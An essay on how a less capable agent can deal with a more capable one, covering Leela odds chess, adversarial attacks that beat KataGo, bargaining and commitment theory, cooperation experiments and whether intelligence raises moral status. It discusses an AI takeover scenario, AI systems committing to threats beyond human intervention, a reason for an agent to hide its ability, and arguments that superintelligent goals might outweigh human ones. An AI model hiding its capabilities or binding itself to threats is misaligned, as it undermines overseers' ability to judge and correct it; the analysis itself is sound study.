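Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games that Leela played without one of its rooks. Its opponents had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved within seconds and played up to 12 games at once. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%. Under Elo's formula, that score corresponds to a rating 155 points above its opponents' average of 2166. So without a rook Leela performed like a player rated 2321, about the level of a FIDE Master,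 a title two steps below grandmaster.

The time limit mattered a lot. In blitz games, mostly with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move, the same version had scored 75% against players from the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela, concludes that the longer time limit raised the humans' performance by about 600 rating points. This is a rough estimate, because different people played the fast and slow games. A 600-point gain would raise a player's expected score from 0.50 to 0.97.

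Time matters so much because a single serious mistake in a long game can lose the advantage. In another contest, people took more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, even though they started far ahead. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of making such a mistake on each move. The chance of avoiding one for 70 moves is 0.98⁷⁰, or 24%. If thinking for longer reduces the risk to 0.5% per move, that chance rises to 70%. In Jerusalem, nobody who played with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program, beat Leela.

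The table gives other grandmasters' results. The scores of Navara, Liang and Benjamin are from VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. Kaufman reported Caruana's score in a forum discussion with Uri Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), and Nakamura's in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Xiong's score is from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

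| Grandmaster | Leela's handicap | Speed | Score (grandmaster first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | A knight | Rapid and blitz | 7–3 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A knight | Rapid and blitz | 4½–9½ |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | A knight | One hour, plus 30 seconds per move | 4½–3½ |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | A knight | Blitz | ½–8½ |
| Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | Blitz | 4½–9½ |
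| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Its queen for a knight | Blitz | 20–14 |

Caruana was second in the world rankings and Benjamin was 60 years old with a rating of 2473, but Benjamin did much better because he had more time. Xiong was the only one of the many masters and grandmasters in his contest to win more games than he lost.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Between their matches, the developers gave Leela a neural network trained specially for games with a handicap. Leela was already far better than any human at ordinary chess before this change, but that was not enough for it to beat Navara when it played without a knight. Superior ability at one kind of contest may carry over only partly to another that looks very similar.

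Some of the weaker side's success came from knowing the stronger side's weaknesses. VnExpress reports that Benjamin won his first two games by blocking the position with pawns, a structure that chess programs have long handled badly. Leela also allows many early draws by repetition. Kaufman explains that it evaluates positions as if its opponent were strong enough to make the handicapped game even, so it often accepts a draw against someone it would probably have beaten. People noticed this habit, though it didn't help those who needed wins. So Leela is not efficient relative to its opponents in handicap games, even though it beats most of them.

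Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* extends the idea of a handicap to the real world, suggesting that a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's combined military forces if it had a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. The chess results support the idea that skill can make up for a large material disadvantage, but they don't show how large that disadvantage could be in a war. Even in chess it depends on the time available, and in noughts and crosses no amount of skill beats an opponent who knows the game.

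### How good were the opponents?

A victory shows little about the winner's ability unless the judge knows how good the loser was. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, point out that this makes tests of social intelligence, the ability to do well among other agents, circular. To know how hard such a test is, the tester must already know how intelligent the other agents are, which is what the test was supposed to measure.

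Elo ratings avoid the circle by giving up on an absolute scale. Results determine only how players' ratings compare, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction. A rating is therefore meaningful only within the group of players it comes from. From the same games, Kaufman estimated that the version of Leela that exchanges its queen for a knight would be rated about 2582 on the international federation's blitz scale, 2614 on its classical scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com.

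Insa-Cabrera and colleagues discuss an absolute scale called the Darwin–Wallace distribution. It starts with randomly generated agents, most of them very simple, and puts them together in random environments. Agents that do badly are more likely to die, and others take their place. Each generation should be a harder test than the one before, so the level of an agent being tested could be the latest generation in which it does well. They acknowledge that the full process looks too large for any computer to run.

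Their own experiments show another problem with inferring a winner's ability from a loser's failure. They put agents in a maze of nine cells, where one character left rewards behind and another left penalties. A simple program that followed the rewards scored just above 0.5, and a program that moved at random scored about 0. Three learning programs, tested alone, slowly approached the simple program's score. But when the learners competed with each other and the random program, none reached even 0.02 in 10,000 steps.

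The learners scored badly alongside the random program because they kept a table of the situations they had met, and each additional agent multiplied the number of possible situations. A judge who saw only the scores might have thought the learners were facing strong opposition, but other agents can lower an agent's score just by being present, even if they aren't clever.

### A ladder of opponents

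In 2011, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a definition of intelligence that uses a fixed series of increasingly difficult opponents, so the opponents don't have to be measured first. A predictor and an evader play a guessing game. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. Each then sees what the other chose. The predictor beats an evader if it wins every round from some point on.

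For example, a predictor that always repeats the evader's last choice beats an evader that always plays 0, but not one that alternates between 0 and 1. A predictor that repeats the evader's choice from two rounds ago beats both evaders.

Hibbard ranks evaders by how much computing time they use. Each level corresponds to a place in a list of mathematical functions, and evaders at that level can use as much time as the fastest-growing function up to that place allows. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it beats every evader. No predictor reaches every level, because an evader with enough time can simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts, as in Legg's argument about sequences. In an earlier paper, Hibbard described the game as an arms race in computing resources.

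The ladder removes the circularity, since nobody has to know how intelligent the evaders are. But the order of the functions is a choice, as Hibbard and Alexander later acknowledged, so two reasonable ladders may assign the same predictor different levels. The definition also doesn't work as a practical test, because it sets no limit on how many rounds a predictor may lose before it starts winning. After watching a predictor lose a million rounds, a judge still can't rule out that it will win every round from then on.

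Hibbard's evaders also can't toss coins. An evader that tossed a fair coin in every round would win half the time against any predictor, however intelligent. In this game, a weaker agent with a source of randomness can always draw in the long run.

### When more memory doesn't help

The economist Elchanan Ben-Porath proved in 1993 that a weaker player may be able to protect itself even if it cannot make random choices during play. He studied two-player games that repeat forever and in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player picks a finite automaton to play for it, and the stronger player's automata can have more states. A player may pick its automaton at random, but the automaton then follows fixed rules. Each player wants the best long-run average result.

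In a single round of such a game, each player can guarantee itself a certain average by choosing at random in the right proportions. In the guessing game, those proportions are half and half, and each player then wins half the time on average. Ben-Porath showed that as the smaller automaton grows, the larger one's extra states come to give it almost no advantage, unless their number grows exponentially with the smaller one's size.

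Suppose the smaller player may use 1,000 states and its opponent may use a million. Before the game, the smaller player tosses a coin 1,000 times and builds an automaton that plays the results in order, over and over. The larger automaton starts each pass through the list in one of its million states. From any particular state, its chance of guessing at least 600 of the 1,000 random tosses correctly is about 1 in 7 billion, so the chance that any of the million states leads to at least 600 correct guesses is less than 1 in 7,000. The larger automaton will therefore almost certainly never win more than 60% of the rounds in a pass, even after thousands of passes.

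If both automata have ten times as many states, the limit falls to about 53.5% by the same calculation. The larger automaton would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹, to remember any list of 1,000 tosses completely. If it has enough states to identify the automaton it faces, it can win nearly every round.

This is a strong result about memory, but memory is only part of what makes an agent capable. The weaker player must also know the right proportions in which to mix its choices. That is easy in the guessing game, but nobody knows the best way to play chess, and a player who picks chess moves at random will lose. The game must also be repeated many times for the average to matter, and winning early rounds must not give either player more resources.

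### A weak program that beat a strong one

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found that a program could play the board game Go badly and still beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. KataGo played well above the level of the best humans. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary could also run KataGo's network to predict its replies.

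The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by exploiting a blind spot. It made a small group of stones, let KataGo surround them, and then surrounded KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The adversary was weak against ordinary opponents, and human amateurs could beat it.

People could also use the trick themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a top program in 2023 without a computer's help during play. He could predict a serious error by an agent that would have easily beaten him in normal games. But nobody seems to have noticed the blind spot before the adversary found it, so a judge relying on human experts' impressions would have thought KataGo efficient relative to them.

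Later defences only partly worked. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on examples of the attack. It resisted the old adversary, but a newly trained one won 91% of its games. The researchers then trained KataGo through several rounds of attack and defence, and a new adversary still won 81%. An adversary also won 78% of its games against a Go program they built with a different kind of neural network. Most of the new attacks used some version of the same ring.

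These contests favoured the attackers because each adversary could practise for a very large number of games against a copy of its opponent that never learned from losing. A person who lost to the same trick ten times would start looking out for it. The results show that a much weaker agent can sometimes win if it has time to search for a flaw and the stronger agent can't change. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if both could adapt.

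### Chimpanzees and students

People generally do better than chimpanzees on tests of reasoning, but not in every competitive game. Christopher Martin, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2014) had three pairs of chimpanzees, each a mother and her child, play a game like Hibbard's. Each chimpanzee touched the left or right side of a screen. One got pieces of apple if they chose the same side, and the other got them if they chose different sides.

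In some versions, the rewards differed between left and right. Suppose the matcher gets three pieces for a match on the left but only one for a match on the right, while the other player gets the same for any mismatch. The other player should then choose left only a quarter of the time. The matcher would average three-quarters of a piece on either side, so it could not gain by favouring one. If the other player chose left half the time, the matcher could always pick left and average one and a half pieces.

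The chimpanzees' choices were very close to these theoretical proportions. Sixteen students in Kyoto and twelve men from Bossou, a village in Guinea, played similar games, and their choices were further from the theoretical proportions. The people also responded less to changes in the rewards and to what their opponents had done before. Like the chimpanzees, they were not told each other's rewards and could not discuss the game.

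This supports Tooby's point that the lesser of two minds can be better at something. But the chimpanzees didn't play against the people, so the experiment doesn't show who would have won. A player who keeps to the theoretical proportions is hard to exploit but does nothing to exploit an opponent's mistakes. The samples were small, and people who knew the theory could have matched the chimpanzees by using dice to choose their moves.

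### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Wang's adversary beat KataGo, which beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary. A judge that had seen only the adversary's games against KataGo would have concluded that the adversary was superhuman.

A single rating can't describe a cycle. Suppose the three play each other equally often, the adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo, KataGo always beats the amateur, and the amateur always beats the adversary. The amateur then scores 50% overall, the adversary 48.5% and KataGo 51.5%. Elo's method gives them almost the same rating and predicts that every game is nearly even, although all three pairings are lopsided.

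A knockout tournament is no better. If the amateur and the adversary meet in the first round, the amateur wins and then loses to KataGo. If KataGo and the adversary meet first, the adversary wins and then loses to the amateur. Whoever sits out the first round will probably win the tournament, so the organiser decides the result by choosing who sits out. Under a rule that put the winner's goals first, the organiser would also be deciding whose goals came first.

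To detect cycles, a judge needs to test the target against many different opponents and look at each pairing separately. This gives a partial order at best, because agents that beat each other in a circle can't be ranked against one another. It can still show a clear lead, as in chess, where programs beat every human in ordinary games, whatever the humans' styles, so cycles among the humans don't affect the comparison.

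### Conflicts outside games

Players in a game usually start with the same number of pieces, but the sides in a real conflict may start with very different resources. They may also gain resources as they win. An army can use a factory it captures, whereas a chess player can't use a captured rook. The more skilled side can therefore build a growing advantage if it survives long enough, but so can a less skilled side with a large head start.

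Numbers can also outweigh skill. The engineer Frederick Lanchester argued in 1916 that when everyone on each side can fire at everyone on the other, an army's strength is the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of their number. By this rule, 100 soldiers each twice as effective as the enemy's have a strength of 2 × 100² = 20,000. An enemy with 200 ordinary soldiers has 200² = 40,000 and should win with about 141 left. The smaller side's soldiers would need to be four times as effective to match them. Lanchester's rule is a simplification, since an intelligent commander might avoid being fired at by the whole enemy army.

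Both chess players can see the whole board, but people in a conflict usually know different things. A burglar who has the password to a safe can open it without being more intelligent than the person who designed it. A poor poker player who can see the other player's cards will beat a good one. Hidden information may favour either side, so a judge predicting the outcome has to consider what each side knows as well as how well it reasons.

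The real world may also give a more intelligent agent advantages that no game allows. A chess beginner knows every legal move, even if he doesn't know which are good, but people don't know every possible technology. Arbital gives the example of someone in the 11th century who sees the plans for a modern air conditioner and can't tell that it would cool a room. An agent that understands the world better could win with a move that its opponent didn't know was possible. Results from games may therefore underestimate the value of intelligence in some conflicts and overestimate it in others.

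Finally, a war may happen only once. If there are no draws, an agent with a lead of 400 Elo points still has a 9% chance of losing. That risk hardly matters over a season of chess, but it matters a great deal if the loser is destroyed. An agent with the same lead in each of ten such conflicts has only about a 39% chance of surviving them all.

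## How to deal with an agent that may be more capable

A judge often has to act before it knows whether the other agent is more capable. In a few situations it doesn't need to know, because it has a strategy that no opponent can beat. In most other situations, what each side gets depends partly on its intelligence, but also on its alternatives, its willingness to take risks and its existing commitments.

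### Playing safe

Matching pennies is Hibbard's guessing game played with coins. One player wins a penny if the two coins match, and the other wins a penny if they don't. A judge that tosses its coin breaks even on average, however intelligent the target is.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that there is a safe way to play every two-player zero-sum game (one player's gain is always the other's loss) with a finite number of options. His minimax theorem gives each game a value, an average result that one player can guarantee itself and the other can stop it from exceeding.

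Suppose a guard can protect only one of two safes, which hold £300 and £100, and a thief can try only one. If the guard protects the larger safe three-quarters of the time, the thief gets an average of £75 from either:

larger safe: ¼ × £300 = £75

smaller safe: ¾ × £100 = £75

No thief can do better than this, even one who knows the proportions. A guard who tossed a fair coin would lose an average of £150 a night to a thief who always tried the larger safe.

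As the guard's position shows, safe play guarantees only the best result available, which may still be a loss. It also gives up the chance to exploit an opponent who plays badly. If the thief always tries the larger safe, a guard who notices can protect it every night and lose nothing, while a guard who sticks to the proportions set by safe play keeps losing £75.

The guarantee holds only if the judge knows all the options on both sides, the game is small enough to solve, and the judge's random choices are unpredictable. Chess also has a safe strategy, but the game is so large that nobody has found it. In matching pennies, a target that correctly guesses 60% of the judge's coin tosses will win a net total of about 200 pennies in 1,000 rounds.

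The game must also be zero-sum, and most dealings between agents aren't. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a version economists have used in experiments, both get 48 points if they cooperate and 25 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 50 and the other gets 12. A player who defects is sure of at least 25, so the safe choice is to defect. But if both play safe, they get 25 each instead of the 48 they would have got by cooperating.

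### Dividing a hundred

If two agents can gain by agreeing, they have to decide how to share the gain. John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 that starts from what each would get without an agreement. Suppose they are dividing 100 and would otherwise get 40 and 10. Agreement creates an extra 50, and Nash's solution gives each of them half, so they end up with 65 and 35. More generally, it picks the division that maximises the product of the two gains. In this example the product is 25 × 25 = 625, whereas a division of 60 and 40 would give 20 × 30 = 600.

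A judge can use this without deciding who is more capable. Suppose that if the two sides don't agree, they fight, each side loses 25, and the winner takes the 100. The judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the target is equally capable, which would give the judge a 50% chance of winning, and a 50% chance that the target is more capable, which would give the judge a 20% chance. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 35%, so a fight is worth 35 − 25 = 10 to the judge and 65 − 25 = 40 to the target. These are the same figures as in the first example, so the target again gets 65 and the judge 35.

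Either kind of target should accept this offer of 65, because a fight would be worth only 25 to an equal and 55 to a superior. But if each side lost only 5 by fighting, a fight would be worth 75 to a superior, which would then refuse the offer. An equal might also refuse, to pass for a superior. So uncertainty about ability does the most harm when the losses from fighting are small.

In this example intelligence counts because it helps win the fight, but it doesn't always improve what an agent can get alone. A brilliant engineer dying of thirst has little choice but to pay what the owner of the only well demands. The weaker side can also improve its position without becoming more intelligent. If the judge finds another option worth 20 instead of 10, the judge's share rises from 35 to 40 and the other agent's falls from 65 to 60.

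How much each agent gets from a bargain also depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and neither gets anything without an agreement. One is so cautious that it values a guaranteed 25 as much as an even chance of 100, and the other is indifferent to risk. Nash's bargaining solution gives the cautious agent about 33 and the other about 67, even if the cautious agent is the more intelligent of the two.

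An agent can also gain by making the other's alternative worse. In the first example, suppose the target could reduce the judge's 10 to 0 by doing damage, but would lose 4 points itself. The alternatives would then be 36 and 0, and the division would be 68 and 32. The target gains 3 points if the judge believes the threat. But the target would lose 4 points and gain nothing by carrying it out, so the judge has a reason not to believe it unless the target has somehow bound itself to do so.

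### Throwing away the steering wheel

*Conditional Recall* (2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing that an agent can gain by limiting its own options, and adds that this works only if others believe the commitment. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. The table gives A's points first.

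| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose B never looks up from the dashboard and always goes straight. A is a better judge of other drivers, sees this in time and swerves. B wins because A can predict B, while B can't or won't predict A. With these points, A should swerve whenever it thinks B is more than 10% likely to go straight.

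This doesn't make stupidity an advantage in general, because two drivers who never look up will crash. If everyone else swerves when they meet each other, never looking up is an advantage only while fewer than one driver in ten does it. An intelligent driver can get the same advantage by visibly throwing its steering wheel out of the window. Strategic weight in Chicken therefore goes to the agent that the other believes will not give way, whether or not it is the more intelligent one.

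Commitments can also help both sides. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments that rule out an action, as burning one's boats rules out retreat, from those that only attach a penalty to it. It also points out that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional one isn't. If A commits to cooperating whatever B does, B gets 50 by defecting and 48 by cooperating, so B defects. If A commits to cooperating only if B does, B gets 25 by defecting and 48 by cooperating, so B cooperates.

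A less intelligent agent might welcome such an arrangement, because it can check a short, clear commitment even if it can't follow the other agent's reasoning. In one version, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each agent commits to a program that the other can read. But *Conditional Recall* notes that an agent may be able to change its program after the other has inspected it.

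### Racing to commit

If the first agent to commit has the advantage, agents have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this hurry can end in disaster. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, even if somebody created their present options by behaving badly. Such agents will threaten others when they expect to gain from it, and they will give in to credible threats. Each agent therefore wants its opponent to learn of its commitment before the opponent makes one. Being first depends on what the agents know about each other, so an agent can lose the race merely by thinking about what its opponent will do.

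The danger is that both agents commit without knowing what the other has committed to. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that resolve to punish bullying long before they meet. One regards any demand above Nash's solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. For the cautious agent and its partner, Nash's solution was 33 and 67, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about 38 and 62. If the cautious agent insists on 38 and its partner insists on 67, their demands exceed the 100 available, and they fight over a difference of only 5.

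One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to do it well. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He replies that an AI could bind itself just by changing its code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might have less reason to care about its reputation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* adds that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to machines.

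Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, and his argument is weaker for agents that don't fit his description. Threatening an agent that never gives in to threats gains nothing. But refusing to give in isn't a complete defence, because the agent can still suffer if the other side committed to carrying out a threat before learning that the agent wouldn't give in.

A more flexible policy is to refuse unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose the cautious agent thinks its partner deserves 62, and the partner demands 67. If the cautious agent accepts with 92% probability, the partner gets about 61.6 on average, slightly less than if it had asked for 62, so it gains nothing by being greedy. If the partner honestly had a different idea of fairness, the two still reach agreement 92% of the time. The cautious agent needs a view of what is fair and a source of random numbers, but it doesn't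 have to know whether its partner is more intelligent. The policy gives no protection against a partner that has already committed to punishing every refusal.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed a simpler defence, in which an agent simulates the other agent only after making its own commitment. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution can stop a small overlap between two demands from growing into a disaster. A judge that can't tell how capable the other agent is should therefore be slow to make commitments it can't revise, since it may have misjudged both the agent and what the agent will think fair.

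### Guessing how deeply others think

When no strategy is safe, a player has to guess what the others will do. In a common experiment, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to 70% of the average wins a prize. With two players, the lower number always wins, so picking 0 is safe. But picking 0 can lose when there are three players. If the others pick 40 and 50, the average is 30 and 70% of that is 21, so the player who picked 40 wins.

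*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. Step-0 players choose at random. Everyone else assumes the others are all at lower steps and picks the best reply. In the number game, step-0 players average about 50, so a step-1 player picks 35. A step-2 player who thinks 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1 expects an average of 41 and picks 29. An average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games.

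In this model nobody recognises a superior, because every player believes its own strategy is the most sophisticated. This belief is an assumption, and a model can fit people's choices without describing their beliefs correctly. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) tested a related idea, that players underestimate how strongly others respond to the rewards on offer, and found significant evidence of this in some games.

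Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, studied how people play when they know how able their opponents are. They gave 780 University of Arizona students a 60-question test of reasoning with visual patterns, then put them in groups of three and told each student which members of the group had scored in the top half and which in the bottom half. Each group played the number game for ten rounds, with a prize of $6 a round.

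The abler and less able players started out almost the same, with average first choices of 42.9 and 43.6. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of the others, they all pick 0. In the last two rounds, all three players did so 29% of the time in groups of abler players, 15% in mixed groups and 13% in groups of less able players. The average player earned $20 over the ten rounds, and in mixed groups the abler players earned $3.56 more than the others.

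Gill and Prowse estimated how deeply the players reasoned. A level 0 player copies the last round's average, and a player at each higher level picks 0.7 times the number picked by the level below. After an average of 40, level 1 picks 28 and level 2 picks 20.

| Players | With others from their own half | In mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| Bottom half | 1.63 | 1.52 |

The more able players reasoned at a higher level when all their opponents were able too. The less able players didn't reason at a higher level in the mixed groups, where they faced more able opponents. Their measured level was slightly lower there, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

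The less able players didn't adjust even though the researchers had told them who was abler. This is a separate problem from the one in the old argument, that a weaker mind can't recognise a stronger one. The players may not have known how to use the information, or they may have become discouraged, as Gill and Prowse suggest. In a smaller group of 270 students, those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable also played better, though the effect of ability was about 75% larger.

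### Cooperating with a more able partner

In the number game, one player's gain is another's loss. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos studied how ability affects play when both sides can gain. They used the version of the prisoner's dilemma with 48 points for cooperating. After each round there was a 75% chance the same pair would play again, so pairs played four rounds on average.

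A player could try tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players average 192 points each over a game, while a player who always defects against a tit-for-tat partner averages 125. Against a partner who always defects, tit-for-tat averages 87 points and always defecting averages 100. If these are the only two kinds of partner, tit-for-tat is the better choice when the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat partner is above about 16%. To choose, the player has to estimate whether its partner will cooperate, but it doesn't need to estimate how intelligent the partner is.

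In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014) sorted players into groups by intelligence. They report that all the groups started with similar rates of cooperation, but cooperation rose until it was almost complete in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. A later version, *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, suggests that less intelligent players may know a good rule but fail to follow it when defecting offers a quick gain.

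In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) assigned about half of 214 participants in Heidelberg to groups sorted by intelligence and the rest to mixed groups, without telling them how the groups were formed. In roughly the first half of the session, players in the less intelligent groups cooperated about 22% less than players in mixed groups, and players in the more intelligent groups cooperated about 10% more. This time even the less intelligent groups learned to cooperate, but more slowly.

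Mixing raised the earnings of the less intelligent players and lowered those of the more intelligent ones, and average earnings were higher in the mixed groups. Players whose earlier partners had opened by cooperating were more likely to open by cooperating themselves. The less intelligent players could benefit from more intelligent partners without knowing who they were.

In mixed groups, the abler players also became less likely to cooperate again after a partner had defected. Proto and colleagues attribute this to partners' mistakes. If partners often defect by accident, patience is less rewarding, and a player does better with a strategy that punishes more. A weaker agent may therefore get better treatment from a stronger one by being consistent, even if it can't match the other's reasoning.

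### When players know each other's scores

In experiments with 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt, telling players about each other's intelligence made cooperation worse (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*). Some players saw their own test score and a narrow range containing their partner's, and others saw neither.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players who knew they had the higher score were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to open by cooperating. The effect was larger when the scores were further apart. The evidence on lower scorers was mixed, but they earned about 2.3 points less in the first round of each game. The higher scorers did not earn significantly more, so their distrust hurt their partners without clearly helping them.

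Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. The player who gets their preference earns 48 points and the other earns 25. Higher scorers who knew they were the higher scorer insisted on their own preference more often, by about 6 percentage points. But they did not get it more often, because the pairs chose the same option less often. The lower scorers got their preference about 6 percentage points less often.

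These results give a target a reason to hide its ability and give a judge a reason not to say that it thinks it is less capable. However, the results come from students playing for small sums, and the gaps in ability were modest compared with those a judge might face.

In another version, the player who gave way got 12 points instead of 25. The higher scorers tended to concede, and knowing the scores did not significantly disrupt coordination. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that the lower scorers were less willing to accept such a small share, which discouraged the higher scorers from insisting. If so, the less able players had more influence in that game because they had less to lose by refusing.

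## Whether greater intelligence gives an agent's goals more moral weight

Being stronger, richer or harder to frighten can help an agent get its way, but it doesn't make the agent's goals more important morally. Intelligence seems a better reason to give an agent's goals more weight. Most people would save a person from a fire before a dog, and they often explain this by citing reasoning, language or self-awareness. If these abilities give people more moral weight than dogs, an agent with far more of them might outweigh people by as much. To avoid this conclusion, one has to say that intelligence doesn't affect moral weight, or that it stops doing so at a level people have already reached.

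### Equal consideration

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters about an animal is whether it can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. He pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer turned this into the principle that equally strong interests count equally, whoever has them. If a kick hurts a pig as much as it would hurt a professor, kicking the pig is equally bad. The principle doesn't require treating the two alike, since a pig has no interest in voting.

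Thomas Jefferson wrote something similar about people in 1809, after the French bishop Henri Grégoire sent him a book about the achievements of black writers. Jefferson replied that black people's talent, whatever its degree, was no measure of their rights. Isaac Newton understood more than others, he wrote, but this didn't make him lord of anyone's person or property. (Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people during his life, so he didn't live by this.)

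Jefferson was writing about a right to rule over others. A more intelligent agent might have no such right and still have a stronger claim to the last place in a lifeboat. Under the principle of equal consideration, it would have that stronger claim only if it had more to lose by drowning.

The best argument for equal consideration is that intelligence has no obvious connection with what makes harm bad. Being good at algebra doesn't make a headache hurt more. An agent may also be very good at achieving its goals without feeling anything when it succeeds or fails. For example, the chess engine Leela can beat grandmasters even when it starts without one of its rooks, but it presumably feels nothing when it loses.

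### A threshold that people already pass

In a 2009 article on human enhancement, Allen Buchanan leans towards the common view that persons have a higher moral status than animals, and that all persons have the same status. A being is a person if it can act on reasons, hold others accountable and answer for what it does. Some persons do this much better than others, but that doesn't affect their status. Similarly, a 60-year-old has no more votes than a 20-year-old. On this view, a superintelligence would be a very able person with the same moral status as any other person.

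This fits the purpose of accountability. If an agent can understand reasons, others ought to reason with it instead of just pushing it around. They ought to treat an agent that can follow subtler reasons the same way, and it is hard to see what more its greater ability would require of them.

In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan (2008) describes two problems for a threshold of this kind. The first is that it has to separate all humans from all animals, but newborn babies, people with severe dementia and people born with severe cognitive impairments can't reason as it requires. A threshold low enough to include them would also include some animals. The second is that abilities vary by degree among those who pass, so defenders of the threshold have to explain why their moral status doesn't vary too.

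Some philosophers reply that an individual's moral status depends on what is normal for its species. McMahan can't see why the nature of some individuals should determine how others who lack that nature ought to be treated. He thinks nothing can separate all humans from all animals in the way the threshold requires, and he also doubts that people's equality can be explained. If he is right, that equality is a poor reason to rule out a status higher than theirs, because nobody has explained it very well.

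### A status that people could not describe

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012) argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that there are probably moral statuses above that of a person. He calls beings with such a status post-persons. They would have a stronger claim to help than people have, and better protection from harm.

One objection is that extra ability adds nothing above the threshold of personhood. Agar replies, borrowing a distinction from Thomas Douglas, that this may be true only over a limited range. A language school puts everyone with moderate Spanish into the intermediate class, whether they only just got in or nearly qualified for the advanced one, but it puts much better speakers into a higher class. Personhood may likewise cover the whole range of human ability and end somewhere above it. The equality of people would then be no evidence against a higher status,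 because no person has ever been far enough above the rest to reach it.

Agar argues, following Jeff McMahan's work, that a person's protection against being sacrificed for others comes in degrees and is not absolute, so other beings could have more of it. For example, it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant if this were the only way to stop the reactor from destroying a town. Suppose that one may sacrifice a person to save 1,000 others, but a post-person only to save a million people. Post-persons would then have a higher status.

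The objection Agar takes most seriously is that nobody can say what would make a being a post-person. People can easily imagine a being that does enormous sums in its head or reads a 20-volume dictionary in minutes, but such a being just sounds like a very clever person. Agar's reply is close to the old argument about recognising intelligence. If a status depends on a mental ability, beings without that ability will usually be unable to understand what the status requires. Really understanding a way of reasoning means being able to do it, at least badly. For instance, someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof, not just state the result. So if people understood the reasoning that makes a being a post-person, they would already be post-persons, though perhaps not very capable ones.

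Beings of lower status might notice that others often make them suffer for some purpose, without understanding why this was justified.

If Agar is right about this, people's failure to describe a higher status is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a higher status exists. She also thinks that people would have a 95% chance of being unable to describe it if it exists, and would certainly be unable to if it doesn't. When she learns that people can't describe one, she should lower her probability only from 50% to about 49%.

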